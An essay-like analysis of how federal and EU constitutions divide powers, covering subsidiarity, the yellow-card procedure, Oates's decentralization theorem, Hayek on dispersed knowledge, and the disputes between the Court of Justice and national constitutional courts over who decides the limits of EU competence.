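Drafters have already had to deal with lists going out of date. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 covers any toxic chemical unless it is meant for a permitted purpose, and uses lists mainly to organize inspections. The United States Congress put this definition into federal criminal law. Prosecutors then used it against a Pennsylvania woman who had spread chemicals on a rival's door handle, giving the rival a minor burn on the thumb. In *Bond v. United States* (2014) the Supreme Court rejected the prosecution because it found no clear sign that Congress had meant to take over the punishment of local assaults. The law's subject was weapons, but its definition reached a quarrel between neighbors because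 it depended on the user's intentions.

The founders could combine the two methods, as Davies says most regulatory powers do. They might let the center prevent such weapons only by licensing and inspecting places that hold listed materials or equipment, and let it extend the list with the consent of most units. The center would then have no power over schools or private messages. But it would be slower to act whenever a new danger appeared, and with millions of lives at stake, it would be hard to persuade people to accept that delay.

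### Devices that protect a list

A reserved list, such as Canada's provincial one, names the subjects that belong to the units, which gives a court a more definite text to weigh against the center's claims than the Tenth Amendment does. It works best against a center whose own powers are also defined by subject. In the EU, the center's law can limit members even in fields that clearly belong to them. Germany used to bar women from military posts involving weapons. The organization of armed forces is a national matter, but in 2000 the Court of Justice held that the exclusion broke an EU directive on equal treatment, as Spieker recounts. In April 2025 the court likewise ruled against Malta's sale of citizenship, although each country decides who its nationals are. The EU did not gain a general power to run either field, but the members lost some of their freedom in both.

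An express prohibition is more robust because it applies even when the center is acting for a purpose within its powers. The United States Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports from any state, however useful the revenue might be. Article 153(5) TFEU excludes pay from the EU's powers over social policy. Denmark cited this exclusion in challenging a directive on adequate minimum wages, and in November 2025 the court struck out two provisions that interfered directly with how countries set pay. It upheld the rest, so the prohibition protected pay itself but not everything connected with it. In the weapons example, a ban on regulating what schools teach would protect schools better than a statement that education belongs to the units.

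None of this wording protects the units if the center can rewrite it. The EU has the strictest amendment rule of the five, since every member must ratify a treaty change that gives the Union new powers. An American amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Canada generally requires the consent of the federal Parliament and of seven of the ten provinces, together holding at least half the population. A province may opt out of an amendment that reduces its powers. In India, half the state legislatures must approve a change to the lists. Germany requires two-thirds of the federal parliament and two-thirds of the Bundesrat, where the Land governments vote.

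Consent is a weaker safeguard when the same party governs at both levels. In 1976, during a state of emergency, India's parliament moved education from the states' list to the shared one. The Congress party controlled the national government and most states, and enough state legislatures ratified the change. Units may also give up protection because their voters want them to. By 1913 three-quarters of the American states had approved an amendment that moved the choice of federal senators from their own legislatures to voters.

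Some constitutions put a few things beyond amendment. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law forbids amendments that affect the division of the federation into Länder, their participation in principle in legislation, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. It guarantees that there will be Länder, but not that any particular Land will survive or keep a given power. Three southwestern Länder merged into one in 1952, and later amendments have moved subjects between the lists. India's constitution has no such clause, but its Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that Parliament may not destroy the constitution's "basic structure", and the court has since counted federalism as part of that structure.

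Unamendable clauses also protect whatever bad bargains the founders made. Article V of the United States Constitution guarantees that no state will lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. It also barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress prohibit the import of slaves.

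## Subsidiarity as a rule for when the center may act

A list of powers specifies which subjects a center may deal with, but not when it should leave them to its units. Subsidiarity is the EU's rule for deciding this in the fields that both levels share. It came into European law from Catholic teaching, and people accept it for two reasons. Some want each task to go to whichever level will do it best. Others think communities have a claim to run their own affairs, even when somebody else would run them better. In practice the two reasons often support the same division of tasks, but the first becomes a weaker reason to leave tasks to the units as the center becomes more competent.

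### From Quadragesimo Anno to Maastricht

Pius XI (1931) gave the principle its best-known statement in *Quadragesimo Anno*, a letter to the Catholic Church on the social order. Italy's fascist government was then absorbing trade unions and youth groups, as Russia's communist government already had. Pius complained that the many associations once standing between the individual and the state had almost disappeared. He accepted that large organizations now had to do many things that small ones used to do, but he called it "an injustice and at the same time a grave evil" to give a larger association what smaller ones can do.

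His test is only whether the smaller body *can* do the job. On that wording, a parish that runs an adequate school should keep it even if a ministry would run a better one. The principle protects families and guilds as well as local governments. It also obliges larger bodies to help smaller ones (the Latin *subsidium* means help), so it is not simply a case for a small state. The Jesuit Social Research Institute's *Catholic Social Thought (CST) and Subsidiarity* objects to Americans who cite the principle to argue for cutting federal welfare programs.

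By the late 1980s subsidiarity appealed to politicians who wanted opposite things from European integration. Jacques Delors, the president of the European Commission, used it to reassure people that closer union would not create a superstate. The German Länder wanted it as protection because their federal government kept transferring their powers to Brussels. The British government hoped it would slow integration. The Maastricht Treaty, signed in 1992, made subsidiarity a general rule of European law, in a form that all of them could accept. This version applied only to levels of government and replaced Pius's language about injustice with a comparison of results.

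### Efficiency and self-government

The political philosopher Andreas Føllesdal (1998), in *Survey Article*, defines subsidiarity as a rule that tasks should stay with the lower level unless a higher one would perform them more efficiently or effectively. He surveys several traditions that defend such a rule for different purposes, from Althusius's theory of associations to economic theories of federalism.

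On the efficiency reading, local government is a means of getting people what they want. On the self-government reading, people have an interest in making the decisions that shape their common life, and a center wrongs them if it takes those decisions away without a strong reason. In *The Principle of Subsidiarity as a Constitutional Principle in International Law*, Føllesdal puts the burden of argument on whoever wants to centralize. That burden applies on both readings, but it is heavier on the second. A small but reliable improvement is enough to justify centralizing on the efficiency reading, while the self-government reading requires a more serious reason, such as a local government that cannot do the job at all or one whose choices harm outsiders.

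Burbidge (2017), in *The inherently political nature of subsidiarity*, sees a contradiction in how subsidiarity invokes local bodies' ability to decide for themselves, yet relies on a general theory, which those bodies may not share, to determine which decisions should be theirs. The contradiction seems real for the efficiency reading, under which a community keeps a power only while it performs well. It is milder for the self-government reading, where the outside theory only sets limits.

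Vagueness may be a bigger problem. In *Subsidiarity as a Normative Political Concept*, Da Silva and Weinstock describe a presumption in favor of the authority closest to the people affected, which most definitions apply only if that authority is capable of dealing with the issue. People who disagree about which level should run hospitals will usually disagree about what counts as capable. Da Silva concludes in separate work that subsidiarity alone gives little guidance on how to divide constitutional powers.

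### The two tests in Article 5(3)

Outside the EU's exclusive fields, Article 5(3) TEU allows the Union to act "only if and in so far as" a proposal passes two tests. The member states must be unable to achieve its objectives sufficiently through national, regional or local government, and the Union must be able to achieve them better because of the scale or effects of the action. For example, if member states already keep playgrounds safe enough, the Union should not act even if it could make them slightly safer. It should also not act if member states are failing to keep playgrounds safe but it would do no better.

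The first test resembles the encyclical's, and the second is closer to Føllesdal's definition. But both measure success against objectives that the Union itself has chosen. If the objective is for every country to have the same rule, no country can achieve it alone, so the proposal passes both tests however serious or minor the underlying problem is. Davies made this objection in 2006. It is hard to answer because the treaty contains no rule for weighing the Union's objective against the value of letting countries differ.

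Article 5(4) adds the principle of proportionality, under which the content and form of Union action must not go beyond what is necessary. This limits how much the Union does once subsidiarity allows it to act. If countries upstream on a river were polluting those downstream, the Union could probably justify a law, but proportionality would favor a limit on pollution at the border over a compulsory design for every sewage plant.

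### Yellow cards

The Lisbon Treaty of 2009 gave national parliaments a part in applying the rule. They have eight weeks after receiving a draft law to send a "reasoned opinion" explaining why they think it breaches subsidiarity. Under the protocol, published on EUR-Lex, each national parliament has two votes, split between its chambers if it has two, so the present 27 members have 54 votes. Opinions worth a third of the votes (18) force a review of the draft, known as a yellow card. For laws on police cooperation and criminal justice, a quarter (14) is enough. The Commission can then keep, change or withdraw its proposal, but must give reasons.

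An "orange card" requires a majority of the national parliaments' votes and applies only to proposals under the ordinary legislative procedure. If the Commission keeps its proposal after an orange card, either the European Parliament or 55 percent of the governments in the Council can drop it on subsidiarity grounds. National parliaments cannot block a law by themselves, however many object.

The European Parliament's November 2025 resolution, *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity*, counts three yellow cards and no orange cards since 2009.

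The first, in 2012, concerned the right to strike. The Court of Justice had ruled in 2007 that strikes could unlawfully restrict a company's freedom to do business across borders, and the Commission proposed a regulation, known as Monti II, on how to reconcile the right to strike with that freedom. National parliaments' objections carried 19 votes, one more than necessary. The Commission withdrew the proposal, citing a lack of political support, but denied that the proposal breached subsidiarity. It might well have failed anyway, because it needed the agreement of every government.

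In 2013 the Commission proposed a European Public Prosecutor's Office to pursue fraud against the EU budget. National parliaments' objections came to 18 votes, above the lower threshold for criminal justice. The Commission kept its proposal, arguing that national prosecutors were not dealing with such fraud well enough. The governments could not agree unanimously, so in 2017 twenty of them created the office through enhanced cooperation, a procedure that lets some members go ahead without the rest. Countries that objected could stay out because of the unanimity requirement, not because of the yellow card.

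The third card, in 2016, concerned posted workers, whose employers send them to work temporarily in another country. Host countries had to guarantee these workers only the local minimum rates of pay, and the Commission wanted them to receive the same pay as local workers. Parliaments in eleven countries, ten of them in central and eastern Europe, sent opinions worth 22 votes. The Commission replied that posting workers abroad is cross-border by nature and kept its proposal, and a revised directive became law in 2018. The European Parliament says this card had no effect. The eastern parliaments had a real grievance, because lower wages were their companies' main advantage, but it was mostly about the content of the rule rather than the EU's right to make it. A rule for work that crosses a border has to come from a level above both countries or from an agreement between them.

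No fourth card had followed by November 2025. The European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) shows that reasoned opinions fell from 84 in 2013 to 14 in 2024, six of which came from the Swedish parliament. The most contested proposal that year, on how to calculate large companies' taxable income, drew opinions worth six votes. The handover between Commissions meant fewer new proposals than usual in 2024, but it does not explain the long decline. Parliaments have only eight weeks to study a draft and find allies in other capitals. The European Parliament also found little evidence that the Commission changes its proposals much in response to reasoned opinions, which gives parliaments a good reason not to submit them.

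A conference of the parliaments' EU committees has asked for ten weeks and a threshold of a quarter. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on Principles of subsidiarity* (2026) answers that any formal change to the procedure would require a new treaty. In the meantime, the Commission promises a joint reply to the opinions on a proposal whenever they total at least seven votes.

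### The Court of Justice

By June 2026 the Court of Justice had never annulled an EU law on subsidiarity grounds alone. It treats the choice between EU and national action as a political judgment and intervenes only if the legislature has made an obvious mistake. When Poland challenged the EU's ban on menthol cigarettes, it argued that only a few countries, including itself, had many menthol smokers, so each country could deal with the matter alone. The court rejected this in 2016, holding that subsidiarity does not depend on the situation of any single member state and that the Union was better placed to create a common market in tobacco products.

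In 2024 the French National Assembly became the first national chamber to bring its own subsidiarity case under the protocol, challenging a regulation on asylum and migration. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-553/24* (2026) reports that Advocate General Ćapeta, whose advice does not bind the judges, recommended rejecting the case.

The court has been stricter about proportionality. In October 2024 it struck down a requirement that trucks used in international transport return to base every eight weeks. According to the European Commission, the legislators had not shown that they had enough information to judge whether the rule was proportionate, so the court didn't need to decide whether it was. Judges could enforce subsidiarity in the same way, by demanding evidence that national action had not been enough. That would at least make a proposal's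 supporters examine the problem first, though they would still choose the objective.

### Oates's decentralization theorem

Economists have a more exact version of the efficiency reading. In *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), the American economist Wallace Oates considered a public service that benefits only the region receiving it and costs the same whichever level of government provides it. His decentralization theorem states that local governments, each providing the efficient amount for its own residents, will do at least as well as a center that provides any single amount everywhere. If the regions want different amounts, the local governments will do better.

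Suppose two regions of equal size want different levels of sewage treatment. Region A wants level 4 and region B wants level 8. Let each region's loss be the square of the distance between what it wants and what it gets. A uniform level *x* then produces a total loss of

(*x* − 4)² + (*x* − 8)²

The best uniform level is 6, at which each region loses 4 and the total loss is 8. If each region chooses for itself, the total loss is 0. If the regions instead wanted levels 2 and 10, the total loss at 6 would be 32. On this measure, doubling the difference between the regions' preferred levels quadruples the loss from uniformity.

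Now suppose A is upstream of B, and treatment below level 6 in A lets a disease into the river that costs B a further 10. Local choice now costs 10 and the uniform level still costs 8, so the uniform level is better. If the spillover cost less than 8, local choice would still be better. Even with no spillover, the uniform level would be better if providing the service centrally saved more than 8.

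The regions might still manage without a center. A would lose 4 by raising its treatment to level 6, and B would be spared 10. B could therefore pay A any amount between 4 and 10, and both would be better off. Two regions could plausibly reach such a deal, but thirty along the same river would find it much harder, because each would hope the others would pay. A spillover therefore shows that the units "cannot sufficiently achieve" an aim only if they can't settle it among themselves.

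### A center that can treat regions differently

The theorem assumes that the center must provide the same level everywhere. Suppose instead that it knows what each region wants, tries to minimize the total loss, and can tailor its policy. If no river connects the regions, it can provide 4 in A and 8 in B at no loss, as local governments would. If a river connects them, it can require level 6 in A and leave B at 8, for a total loss of 4, which is lower than under the uniform policy or local choice without a deal. Such a center never does worse than local governments, so the efficiency case for local rule disappears.

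Real centers often set uniform policies because their laws require equal treatment or because a single rule is easier to administer. But central policies don't have to be uniform. Many national governments already adjust grants to local conditions, and EU laws often contain exceptions for particular countries.

Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate (2003) modeled a center that can treat regions differently but has a legislature of regional representatives. Since taxpayers everywhere share the cost, a bare majority of representatives can spend heavily on their own regions and neglect the others. This restores the argument that local rule can be more efficient, but the argument depends on how the center makes decisions. It would not apply to a center that had no such legislature and wanted to serve every region well.

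### Hayek on dispersed knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek doubted that a center could ever know enough to tailor its policies well. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), his case against central economic planning, he argued that the knowledge an economy needs never exists in one place. Each person knows a little about "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper, for example, may know which vessels would otherwise sail half empty. Statistics reach the planner late and lump together things whose differences matter locally. Prices let people use local knowledge without anyone collecting it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and its users economize without needing to know why it is scarce.

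In the sewage example, a center that misjudges each region's wishes by 2 loses 4 in each, or 8 in total, which is no better than the uniform policy. Tailoring policy from the center helps only if the center's errors are smaller than that, and it does as well as local choice only if the center makes no errors or local governments make errors just as large.

How long Hayek's argument holds depends on why the center is ignorant. If information arrives late, faster communication will help. If people know things they cannot put into words, the center may be able to infer some of them from what people do. Dishonesty is harder to overcome, since a region that expects others to share its costs has a reason to exaggerate its needs. The most durable difficulty is that some relevant knowledge does not exist yet. Hayek later called competition a discovery procedure, because nobody knows which methods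 work best until somebody tries them. The center could run its own trials, so the need to experiment is a reason to allow some variety between regions, but not necessarily to let the regions control it.

The argument also supports regional governments less strongly than it does markets, because a government of ten million people has most of the same trouble as a central government in finding out what its residents know.

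### When the center knows best

If Hayek is wrong, and the center knows and provides exactly what every region wants, A gets level 4 and B gets level 8, just as if each had decided for itself. On the efficiency reading, nothing is missing. But an adult whose parents chose their job and home, and always chose well, could reasonably object that the choice was not their parents' to make. A region can make the same complaint, however good the center's decisions are.

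The region would also depend on the center's good will. If the center's aims changed, the region would have no power of its own and perhaps nobody left with experience of governing. Governing themselves might also have led residents to different preferences from those the center measured beforehand, since people often work out what they want by arguing about it. If the residents of A had had to set their own budget, they might have settled on level 7, or accepted dirtier water to keep a theater open.

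On the self-government reading, A may even make mistakes. If A chooses level 4 when level 5 would suit its people better, an efficient center should provide level 5, but a defender of self-government would let A keep level 4, provided that the people who made the choice bear the loss.

A regional majority might overrule a town that wants a different policy, much as a distant center might. Pius XI's version of subsidiarity gives the town a claim against the region as well as against the state. Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union mentions local government but doesn't make a member state share power with its towns. A local majority can also use self-government to mistreat a minority. *The Principle of Subsidiarity as a Constitutional Principle* (Føllesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli, 2015) gives the protection of human rights as an example of a problem that appeals to subsidiarity alone do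 not fully resolve.

The self-government reading does not entitle A to infect people downstream either, since they have had no say in A's decision. Under this reading, if the two regions could not reach a deal, the center could require level 6 from A, but A would still decide how to reach that level and which of its residents should pay.

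## Who decides where the center's powers end

Suppose the center orders region A to treat its sewage to a set standard, and A replies that the center has no power over sewage. If the center decides who is right, it is judging its own case and may find that its powers reach as far as it wants. If A decides, every other region can do the same, and a law meant for all of them will apply only where the local government agrees with it. The center and A could bring in an outside judge, but someone has to choose that judge, and someone has to decide what to do if the judge gets it wrong.

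German lawyers call the authority to decide how far one's own authority extends *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*. A legislature that has it can give itself new powers, and a court that has it makes the final decision on where existing powers end. Under the principle of conferral, the EU lacks the legislative kind, but Europe's courts disagree about whether it has the judicial kind. The distinction is hard to maintain in the long run, because a court whose mistakes nobody can correct may enlarge the center's powers one interpretation at a time.

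### The Supreme Court of the United States

In 1789 Congress gave the Supreme Court the power to review state courts' rulings on federal law. Virginia's highest court rejected that power in a dispute over land that had belonged to Lord Fairfax. Its judges agreed that federal law bound them, but they thought that Virginia was a separate sovereign whose courts could interpret that law for themselves. In *Martin v. Hunter's Lessee* (1816), Justice Joseph Story answered that equally learned judges in different states would read the same statute or treaty differently, so federal law would vary from state to state. The Court then bypassed the Virginia judges by affirming the trial court's decision.

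In 1832 South Carolina claimed the right to judge for itself whether federal laws were constitutional. Acting on Calhoun's theory, a state convention declared two federal tariffs void within the state from February 1833, barred appeals to the Supreme Court over them, and threatened to secede if Washington used force. President Andrew Jackson replied that no union could survive if each member could cancel its laws. No other state joined South Carolina. In March 1833 Jackson signed a compromise tariff and a law authorizing force on the same day. The convention withdrew its ordinance, then declared the force law void, which had no practical effect because the tariff dispute was over. Nullification failed as a legal doctrine, though the threat of it helped South Carolina get a lower tariff.

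Jackson was less firm with Georgia. In 1832 the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, so the state had unlawfully imprisoned two missionaries who worked there. The Court had no means of its own to make a state obey, and Jackson took no steps to free the missionaries. Georgia kept them in prison for months after the ruling.

A later president did use force. In 1957 Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock, three years after the Court had ruled school segregation unconstitutional. President Eisenhower sent in the 101st Airborne Division. The school board then asked to postpone desegregation because of the turmoil. In *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958), the Court refused the request and declared that its interpretation of the constitution binds every state official, in an opinion signed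 by all nine justices. Faubus then closed the city's public high schools for a year, until a federal court struck down the law that had allowed it.

*Martin* and *Cooper* both made states obey federal law. They are good evidence that a central court can keep the law uniform, but they don't show that it will restrain the center. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes thought uniformity mattered more. He said in 1913 that the Union would not come to an end if the Court could no longer strike down acts of Congress, but that it would be in danger if the Court could not strike down state laws. That priority is reasonable for someone trying to hold a union together, but a state worried about the center would want a judge who cared at least as much about restraining it. The states have little say in choosing the justices, because the president nominates them and the Senate, whose members no longer answer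 to the state legislatures, confirms them.

### The Court of Justice and its critics

The EU's members have much more influence over who sits on the Court of Justice. Each has one judge there, and the governments appoint them all by common accord for renewable six-year terms. Yet critics accuse this court, too, of favoring the center. Riedl (2025), in *National Limits, European Claims*, counts only four cases in which the court has found that EU institutions overstepped their powers, and contrasts this with its strict review of member states. The small number suggests that letting the units appoint the judges is not enough to make a court protect them, perhaps because judges who spend their careers applying EU law come to value its unity. It does not prove bias, though, since legislators with good lawyers will avoid the most obvious breaches.

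In *Foto-Frost* (1987), the Court of Justice claimed exclusive authority to declare EU acts invalid. A German dealer had imported binoculars made in East Germany, and the European Commission decided that Germany had to collect duty on them. A tax court in Hamburg doubted that the decision was lawful and asked whether it could set it aside. The Court of Justice answered that national courts may uphold EU acts but not declare them invalid, because conflicting rulings could threaten the unity of EU law. It then declared the Commission's decision invalid.

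The EU has no troops to send, so its court relies on national judges, who refer questions to it and apply the answers. As Eunews reports, the Court has held that these judges must be able to refuse to follow their own constitutional court when its ruling conflicts with EU law, and that nobody may discipline them for it. This bypasses a resisting high court through the judges beneath it, as Story's order did in *Martin*. If a member state persists in a breach, the Commission can sue it and, if the state ignores the judgment, return to court to seek financial penalties.

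### The German cases

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has never accepted that the Court of Justice alone decides where EU powers end. In its Maastricht judgment of October 1993, it let Germany ratify the treaty but reserved the power to review EU acts. It reasoned that EU law has force in Germany only because a German statute approved the treaties, so an EU act that goes beyond the powers that statute transferred would not bind anyone in Germany. Any German voter can bring a case over such an act, on the theory that a vote for the national parliament loses its value if powers pass to the EU without parliament's consent.

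In its Lisbon judgment of 2009, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set out two kinds of review. In ultra vires review, it examines whether an EU institution has acted beyond its powers. In identity review, it examines whether an EU act touches the unamendable core of the Basic Law. A year later, in *Honeywell*, the court made ultra vires review much harder to use. The Court of Justice had found a general principle of EU law against age discrimination and used it to override a German statute on fixed-term contracts for older workers. An employer complained that the Court of Justice had invented the principle. The Federal Constitutional Court (2010) rejected the complaint. It held that it would step in only if a breach was manifest and shifted power away from the member states in a structurally significant way, and only after the Court of Justice had had a chance to rule.

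The next dispute began in 2012, when the European Central Bank (ECB) announced that it might buy the bonds of troubled euro countries under a program called Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT). *The OMT Judgment of the German Federal Constitutional Court* recounts that the German court referred the case to the Court of Justice in January 2014, the first time it had done so. In June 2015 the Court of Justice held that the program was within the ECB's mandate. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints and Organstreit proceedings against the OMT programme* (2016) reports that the German court rejected the complaints a year later, on the condition that the ECB respect the limits the Court of Justice had set.

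The same procedure ended differently with the Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP), under which the ECB had bought more than €2 trillion of government bonds to raise inflation. The German court referred the program to the Court of Justice in July 2017, and the Court of Justice upheld it in December 2018. On 5 May 2020 the German judges rejected that ruling as incomprehensible and arbitrary. The ECB may make monetary policy, while economic policy belongs mainly to the member states, and buying bonds on this scale also affects savers, house prices and government budgets. The German court thought the Court of Justice had hardly weighed those effects and so had left the boundary between the two policies without any real control. According to Mayer's *The Ultra Vires Ruling*, this was the first time the German court had declared EU acts ultra vires, though Mayer thinks it was the German judges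 who exceeded their powers.

The German court could not give orders to the ECB, so it ordered German institutions to act. The government and the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, had to press the ECB for an assessment of whether the program was proportionate. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, had to stop taking part after three months unless the ECB provided one. The ECB discussed the program's costs and benefits at its June meeting, and the Bundesbank passed the documents, some of them classified, to the finance ministry. On 2 July the Bundestag resolved by a large majority that the assessment was good enough. The complainants asked the court to enforce its judgment more strictly and to let them see the documents. The court refused because the government and parliament had wide discretion in how to carry out the judgment (Federal Constitutional Court, *Unsuccessful applications for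 an order of execution*, 2021).

The Bundesbank never had to withdraw. The judgment made the ECB explain its decisions in more detail, but there is little sign that it changed what the ECB did. The Commission opened proceedings against Germany in 2021 and closed them that December, after the German government promised to do what it could to prevent a repetition. That was a strange promise, because the government cannot tell an independent court how to rule. Poland's prime minister at the time, who was in conflict with the Court of Justice over his government's control of judges, praised the judgment as one of the most important in the EU's history.

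The German court has been more cautious since then. It rejected a challenge to the EU's pandemic recovery fund in 2022. In September 2025 it decided the case of Vera Egenberger, who belonged to no church and had applied unsuccessfully for a job with a Protestant welfare organization, the Diakonie. In 2018 the Court of Justice had held that judges must be able to check whether a job really requires church membership, and German labor courts then awarded Egenberger compensation. The Diakonie argued that the Court of Justice's ruling was ultra vires. Verfassungsblog's *Egenberger* (2025), by Mattias Wendel and Sarah Geiger, explains how the German court avoided a conflict. The German court found the Court of Justice's interpretation defensible and left EU law in force, but it ruled for the Diakonie because the labor court had given too little weight to the freedom that EU law still leaves to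 churches.

Wendel and Geiger praise the outcome but not the review itself. They note that the German court relied only on academic writing in German to judge whether an interpretation of European law was tenable. That is a narrow sample of opinion about a law that applies in 27 countries, and probably no national court could avoid the problem entirely.

The German court made such challenges harder still in November 2026, when it dismissed two cases against the ECB's pandemic bond purchases. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Inadmissible challenges to the Pandemic Emergency Purchase Programme (PEPP)* (2026), complainants must address the reasoned views of the German government and parliament on where EU powers end, if those bodies have examined the question properly. This makes a clash between courts less likely, but also gives more weight to politicians who may have welcomed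 the disputed measure.

### Refusals in Prague and Copenhagen

The Czech Constitutional Court had declared an EU ruling ultra vires eight years before the German court did. When Czechoslovakia split up, Slovakia became responsible for some Czechs' pensions because their employers had been based there. Slovak pensions were lower, so the Czech court required its own state to make up the difference for Czech citizens. In *Landtová* (2011) the Court of Justice held that limiting the supplement to Czech citizens living in the Czech Republic was discrimination. In January 2012 the Czech court held that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers, because EU rules on people who move between countries did not apply to the division of a state whose citizens had stayed where they were.

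Denmark's Supreme Court refused to follow the Court of Justice in the 2016 *Ajos* case. Danish law denied severance pay to some dismissed employees who were old enough to draw a pension. The Court of Justice told the Danish judges to set the statute aside, relying on the same principle against age discrimination that the German court had let stand in *Honeywell*. The Danish court answered that parliament had never agreed, when Denmark joined, to let an unwritten principle override a clear statute in a dispute between private parties. The same principle could therefore override a statute in Germany but not in Denmark, as Story had warned could happen.

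Neither refusal did the EU much visible harm. The Czech case affected a small group of pensioners, and Denmark had already amended its statute. The Commission did not take either country to court over its refusal. The EU can evidently survive occasional defiance on minor matters, but these cases are weak evidence about what would happen if a large country refused to obey a ruling on trade or the euro.

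### Commission v Poland

The Court of Justice ruled on national review of EU powers in a case about Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, a much less reputable court. In 2015 a new Polish parliament, led by the Law and Justice party, replaced judges whom the previous parliament had elected to the Tribunal. The Tribunal held that three of the earlier elections were valid, but the new parliament's choices eventually took those three seats. In 2021 the reshaped Tribunal declared that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers by ordering Poland to suspend a disciplinary regime for judges. It also found parts of the EU treaties, as the Court of Justice interpreted them, incompatible with the Polish constitution.

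The Commission sued in 2023. Poland's government changed that December, and the new government accepted every complaint. The Court still ruled on the case, on 18 December 2025. It found that the Tribunal had broken EU law and that the irregular appointments meant it was not an independent court.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went well beyond the facts of the Polish case. It reasoned that the treaties set the limits of EU powers, so finding those limits means interpreting the treaties, on which the treaties give it the final word. A national court may decide what its constitution allows the country to accept on joining. After that, the country is bound, subject only to any reservations in its accession terms. A national court that suspects the EU has exceeded its powers must refer the question to the Court of Justice, even when the suspected overreach is the Court's own or the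 national court thinks the country's constitutional identity is at stake.

The best argument for the judgment is that any right of refusal would have to belong to every member state's court. Poland's Tribunal used the same vocabulary as the German court to shield a government that was taking control of the judiciary. If each court could decide for itself when the EU had gone too far, states that obeyed rulings they disliked would be at a disadvantage against states that didn't. The Court makes this point by linking the primacy of EU law to the equality of the member states. According to the Jacques Delors Institute, EU law prevails only until the members revise the treaties or the Court changes its mind, and national courts can argue with the Court in the meantime.

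Riedl makes the best case against it. The EU has only the powers that national parliaments gave it, so it should not be the only one to decide how far they extend. If the Court of Justice misreads a limit, a national court that refers the question again is asking the same court to admit its mistake. Member states can overrule it by changing the treaties, but any government that likes the new reading can block the change. A mistake in the EU's favor could therefore be almost impossible to reverse. Less measured critics reached a similar conclusion. According to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional tribunal violated European law, rules EU court* (2025), a former Law and Justice prime minister called the judgment a "usurpation".

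The Court's reasoning is consistent if you start from the treaties, but the German court starts from its own constitution, and neither can refute the other's premise. The judgment seems strongest against a court like the Polish one, which rejected EU rulings without referring any question to the Court of Justice. It is less convincing against a court that referred a question, received an evasive answer and refused to comply as a last resort, yet the Court treats both alike when it didn't have to. In Verfassungsblog's *Kangaroo Courts and EU Law* (2026), Jakub Jaraczewski and Laurent Pech argue that it should first have asked whether the Polish tribunal was a court at all. They suspect that much of the judgment was aimed at the German court.

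### What followed in 2026

The judgment was hard to carry out in Poland even though the government agreed with it. Jaraczewski and Pech explain that President Karol Nawrocki, an ally of Law and Justice, had made clear that he would not sign any law on the subject, and the governing coalition could not override him. The government was waiting for enough seats on the Tribunal to fall vacant. If the Commission sought fines, it would be punishing a government that wanted to comply. The Commission had also given up its main leverage when it released the EU funds it once withheld from Poland.

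Koen Lenaerts, the president of the Court of Justice, defended the Court's position in a lecture in Bucharest in March. In *A Constructive Dialogue* (2026), he argues that judges who disagree with the Court should talk to it, and that unilateral action by courts has no place in the EU's legal order. The Court also extended its own reach in *Commission v Hungary*, where it held for the first time that a member state could breach the EU's founding values in Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union as such, in addition to breaching particular laws. SIEPS's *The Autonomous Role of Article 2 TEU* (2026) welcomes the high threshold of serious and systemic violations of fundamental rights, because it protects the principle of conferral. Under the Polish judgment, though, only the Court of Justice may decide whether a case meets that threshold.

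A dispute in Romania showed how readily people might apply the Polish precedent to other courts. In August two members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission asking it to make a €770 million payment to Romania depend on the fate of a statute on which the country's constitutional court had ruled a week earlier. The case concerned Timișoara's mayor, a German citizen who they argued held office under EU law. Pîrvulescu (2026), in *Nobody Called Karlsruhe Captured*, agrees that the court's decision was badly reasoned but objects that the letter treated a bad judgment as proof of a captured court.

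### Ways out

Joseph Weiler, a scholar of EU law, proposed a Constitutional Council in the 1990s. It would review laws after they were adopted but before they took effect, and would rule only on whether the EU had the power to pass them. The president of the Court of Justice would chair it, the other members would be sitting judges from national constitutional courts, and no country would have a veto. After the PSPP judgment, Weiler and Daniel Sarmiento suggested a mixed chamber inside the Court of Justice instead. It would hear appeals against the Court's rulings on EU powers, and the Court's president would preside over equal numbers of EU and national judges.

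In *No Elegy for Ultra Vires* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Riedl proposes regulating national review rather than replacing it. A national court would first have to distinguish an ordinary legal error from a real seizure of power, then consult the Court of Justice and accept its answer if the reasoning was methodologically sound. A court that used the procedure to dismantle the rule of law would lose the right to refuse. Others would deliberately leave open who decides, as in MacCormick's picture of legal orders in which none ranks above the rest.

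| Arrangement | Who appoints the judges | Who enforces the ruling | What happens on defiance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Council | Each country appoints its own, and the Court of Justice supplies the chair | EU institutions, by not bringing a rejected law into force | A country that ignores an approved law risks a Commission lawsuit and fines |
| Mixed chamber | Governments jointly appoint the EU judges, and each country its own | National courts and authorities | The Commission can sue and seek fines |
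| Riedl's procedure | Governments jointly for the Court of Justice, and each country for its own court | National authorities, each in its own country | The EU act has no effect in that country, and the Commission may sue |
| Question left open | The same as today | Each court relies on its own authorities | The two sides negotiate, and nobody can impose an end |

The council's great advantage is that it could stop a law before anyone relies on it, which is much easier than undoing the law later. But it would have missed most of the German disputes, because they involved no new legislation for it to examine. *Honeywell* and *Egenberger* were about how the Court of Justice had interpreted the law, and the bond cases were about decisions of the ECB.

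A mixed chamber could have heard all of these cases. The German court would find it harder to call a ruling arbitrary if constitutional judges from several countries had helped to write it. The chamber's weak point is its composition. If the EU and national judges split evenly, the president's vote would decide, unless the rules required a larger majority. The country that brought the complaint might have no judge in the chamber, while a government that had packed its own constitutional court might have one. Creating either body would probably require a treaty change, which governments that benefit from the present arrangement could refuse.

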